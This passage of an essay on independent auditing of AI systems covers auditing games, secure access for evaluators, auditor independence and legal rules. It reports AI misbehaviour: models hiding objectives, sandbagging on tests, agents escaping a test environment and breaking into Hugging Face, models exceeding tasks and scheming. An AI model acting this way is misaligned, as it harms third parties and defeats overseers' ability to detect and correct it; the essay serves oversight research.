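Researchers also compare kinds of access through auditing games, in which one group trains a secret behaviour into a model and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while the team limited to an API did not. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that the model had learned, and learned to hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. One was that they prefer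 recipes containing chocolate. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more. It is also weak evidence about API access in general, because only one team was limited to an API.

Later work is less favourable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

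Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group that had learned its behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use a tool or misread its results. The best black-box tool requires control over the raw text the model reads, which an ordinary chat API may not allow.

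*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors misjudged most of the models even when they could examine the models' internals, and did only slightly better once they could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities of every model that had been holding back. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

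Comparing two versions of a model may be more productive. *Diff Mining* describes a method that compares the scores models give to possible next tokens, and applies it to a public replication of the 2025 game. The tokens it picked out, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", pointed to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs. An auditor with token scores from before and after an update might therefore learn some of what the training changed without seeing the weights.

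In all these games, the hidden behaviour was in the weights, and the games tested how well auditors could discover it. An auditor of a chatbot often already knows the behaviour and wants to find out which layer produced it. In that case, being able to turn off the filters and the system prompt separately could be more useful than access to all of the model's activations.

### Sharing access securely

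Most of the switches pose little risk of exposing the company's weights. An auditor can turn a filter on and off through a research API without seeing any part of the model. For deeper analysis, the auditor can send programs that run on the company's hardware and return only their results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights.

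Deciding which results are safe to return can be hard. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. They recommend letting the company object to a request but having someone else decide. They also describe letting auditors develop their tests on a mock model with full access, then submit the finished tests to run on the real one.

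Secure enclaves, which use the same kind of protected hardware as attestation, could let the company load its model and the auditor load the test questions without either reading the other's material. This would make it harder for the company to prepare answers in advance. According to Charnock and colleagues, existing systems require everyone to be online at the same time, and the technology needs to become more efficient before companies can rely on it for large computations.

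For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce of AI developers, evaluators and security specialists that is studying the risks of such arrangements.

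### The price in independence

The deeper the access, the more an auditor depends on the company. An auditor who needs permission to come back for the next model has a reason to avoid criticising the current one, especially if the company is also paying. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a similar trade-off for a company's own auditors. Compared with outside firms, in-house teams reduce the risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence.

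A 2026 investigation shows how a company can limit what on-site evaluators learn. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

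Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

These rules can't guarantee that a switch labelled "filter off" turns the filter off, or that the research endpoint runs the same system as the product. To check the second point, a separate team could send a set of prompts to the app before the evaluators start work, using ordinary accounts that the company has no reason to suspect. The evaluators would then run the same prompts on the research endpoint with every layer switched on. If the app left 44% unanswered and the endpoint left only 30%, and chance can't explain the gap, the two systems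 differ. Switching off layers on that endpoint would then be a poor guide to what causes the app's behaviour.

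## Who grants access to auditors, and on what terms

Most of the auditors in the studies so far had no special agreement with the company whose system they tested. They opened ordinary accounts or bought API access, accepting the same terms of service as any other customer. Companies invite a much smaller group to see more of their systems, on terms each company sets.

### Testing without an invitation

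Companies' terms tend to allow automated testing through the API and forbid it in the app. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred users from extracting output automatically or bypassing safety measures, and required accurate details at registration. Anthropic's consumer terms barred access by bot or script unless the user had an API key or the company's permission. An auditor comparing the two channels can therefore openly automate the API tests, but scripting the same questions in the app would probably break the contract, as would registering a test account with an invented child's date of birth.

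The most likely penalty is a closed account. Closures can bias an audit as well as delay it, because the accounts that sent the riskiest prompts are the most likely to be closed, so the remaining answers will come disproportionately from milder conversations.

Criminal charges against auditors who break a website's terms are less likely than they once seemed. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to a computer, and researchers feared that breaking a site's terms might count as unauthorised access. Christian Sandvig, who helped set out the five audit designs, and other researchers who wanted to look for online discrimination challenged the law. In 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a site's terms isn't by itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*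 the following year. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, against the sites' terms, was not enough to justify charges.

Companies can still sue. In 2022 a court ruled that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts, although an appeals court had found that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the computer-crime law. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later ran the *Fake Friend* tests, over how it had gathered posts for its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a small organisation to fight.

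Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a legal right to publicly accessible data from large online platforms and search engines. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, partly because its terms stopped eligible researchers from scraping public posts. This right is of little use to auditors of chatbots, because a chatbot's answers usually appear only in one user's account.

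A second right under Article 40 could be more useful. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data to study systemic risks. If the rule covered a chatbot's provider, a vetted researcher might ask how often a filter blocked answers to teenagers. Auditors of services the rule doesn't cover still have to consider contract law, and data-protection law if they collect personal information.

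In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies make two promises to researchers acting in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because anyone trying to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that companies could at least explain suspensions and hear appeals.

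The closest thing to an industry-wide response is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators they give access to under the code, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. The promise doesn't protect evaluators whom no company has selected. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice.

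### What invited evaluators receive

Government testers have received some of the access most useful for separating a filter from a model. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), classifier scores and several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully guarded. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that let the UK institute test with some safeguards switched off. These testers were looking for ways around the safeguards. They could presumably have measured how much each layer contributed to refusals, but the companies' accounts concentrate on the weaknesses that were found and fixed.

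A test of Claude Mythos 5 shows what unfiltered access can reveal. The UK institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the cyber safeguards that ship with models such as Fable 5 were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. The safeguards can't have affected this behaviour, so the nine runs are much better evidence about the model than about a product with the safeguards on, though the result also depended on the task and the open internet connection.

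Private contractors also work this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. Anthropic says such tests are normally run without the cyber safeguards that released models have. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Even without those safeguards, a false statement in the prompt could have influenced what the model did.

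Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, has received models before their release. In 2025 Anthropic gave it an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that version, and Anthropic released a later one. Anyone who quoted Apollo's finding as a description of the public model would be confusing two versions, a mistake that outsiders often can't avoid.

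The non-profit METR has had the widest range of arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk of AI agents inside those companies acting against the companies themselves. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed the companies' approval to release non-public evidence.

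Since October 2026, METR has also had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, office space and use of internal tools. They could probably find out which layer stopped an answer by looking it up or asking an engineer. But METR's reviews so far have been about catastrophic risk, so it may never investigate a question like why the Claude app declines to discuss drug doses.

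### When the evidence stays inside the company

An invited evaluator may see evidence that is unavailable to readers, who see only the conclusion. For example, METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was done under an agreement that predated the employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

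METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. METR also described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR read some examples that were missing from the public version, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

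Someone who read only the public report would therefore probably have rated the monitoring too highly. Reading the review as well would show them the direction of the error but not its size, and they couldn't check whether METR had interpreted the missing examples correctly. The review has no redactions, which is reassuring about METR's conclusions, but readers still can't see what Anthropic left out of its own report.

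Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a company's readers might miss. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic, partly on the basis of its own tests, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the published evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR (2026) had done the same in March for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which it received unredacted.

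METR had much more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers of such a notice still lack the evidence, but they know where to be careful. The equivalent in a chatbot audit would be a statement that the auditor had seen each filter's verdicts and that the company had removed them from the published version.

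### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems had more data and a narrower scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

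OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out limitations in this data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The researchers revised their report substantially after each return visit. To check for gaps in the data, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Few outside auditors have been able to test a company's data this way.

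About 95% of the agents that took part ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The researchers couldn't query the internal model. OpenAI told them that it had shut the model down after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and the researchers thought this had led the agents to look for ways to cheat. Without access to the model, the researchers couldn't run it on solvable tasks to see how much of the behaviour depended on the tasks being impossible.

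OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers for the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the question was outside their remit. An auditor could have tested OpenAI's claim without the internal model by running the saved transcripts through the production classifiers and counting what they flagged. Without such a test, the evidence that the deployed product would have behaved differently is mainly OpenAI's own statement.

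The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but its cyber classifiers interfered until OpenAI supplied a version without them. So OpenAI can give outsiders an unfiltered version of a public model within days when it wants to.

OpenAI could redact parts of the report, but not the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how the internal model was trained and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. They admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. This admission makes the report easier to assess, and it is a reason to read its mild criticism of OpenAI with some care.

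### What the law requires

No law in the table gives an uninvited auditor a general right to switch off a chatbot's filter or read its system prompt. The laws differ in whether they apply to the model, the product or both.

| Rule | Status | What it reaches | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Mainly the model | The Commission can demand access and appoint experts |
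| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | The model and some layers around it | Free access for selected evaluators of systemic risks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force | The product, if the Commission has designated it | Data for qualifying and vetted researchers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The model and its developer | None |
| US voluntary framework | Executive order of June 2026 | The model, before release | Government only |
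| FRONTIER Act | A bill in October 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Depends on the final text |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Proposed | The product | Depends on the final text |

The EU's code comes closest to what an auditor needs. For the systemic risks it covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, signatories promise selected evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Comparing the two could show how much the safety measures change a model's behaviour, though an evaluator would still have to separate the effects of refusal training from those of filters. The promise exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and it doesn't clearly cover audits of election questions or dieting advice.

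SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to disclose information, but not to give outsiders access. They must all publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and state in their reports how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. All of these developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow and centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and didn't trigger a report.

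Under the US framework, companies can give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works like licensing in practice. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding details in early November, so outsiders couldn't judge how the government's tests relate to the products people use.

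Congress may change this, though probably not soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's version. If either bill hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

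Bill C-34 would focus on the harm that a deployed service does to its users. A regulator enforcing it could act on what the app produced without knowing whether the model or a filter caused the harm, though the company would still need to know in order to fix the problem.

### Who chooses the auditors

In nearly all the arrangements above, the company decides who gets access. The exceptions are in Europe, where a national regulator vets researchers under Article 40 and the Commission appoints its own experts under the AI Act.

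Companies have reasons to be selective about who gets access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious users, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants trusted evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Goyal and colleagues also cite the privacy of users' data, and note that people have copied models' abilities and extracted training data even through ordinary API access. These are good reasons for a company to control who handles weights or private chats, but they don't explain why it should also control what an auditor may conclude.

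Anthropic has given up part of that control. In the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can't veto what the METR team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are clearly better than the October review's. Anthropic still had the right to redact anything non-public from the November review, which was published three weeks after the announcement.

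Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic is inadequate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The social ties matter too, though they may be hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills.

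Who pays for audits is a separate problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. No standards for such evaluations exist yet. Brundage and colleagues criticise the current use of individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They want an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors.

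International declarations have left these choices to the companies. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that in November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and Google and Meta didn't sign it.

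Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether anyone is ready to audit these companies in private. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra argues that researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A private verdict from a few experts therefore isn't worth much, and the evidence should be public so that others can dispute it.

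The case for publication is even stronger when the question is only which layer produced a behaviour. Suppose an invited auditor found that an app left 44% of a set of questions unanswered with its filter on and 20% with it off. Publishing those numbers would reveal nothing about the weights or any user's private data, and would give attackers little they couldn't learn by trying the app. The company might still find the numbers embarrassing, because developers would see how much of the app's caution is missing when they buy the model alone.
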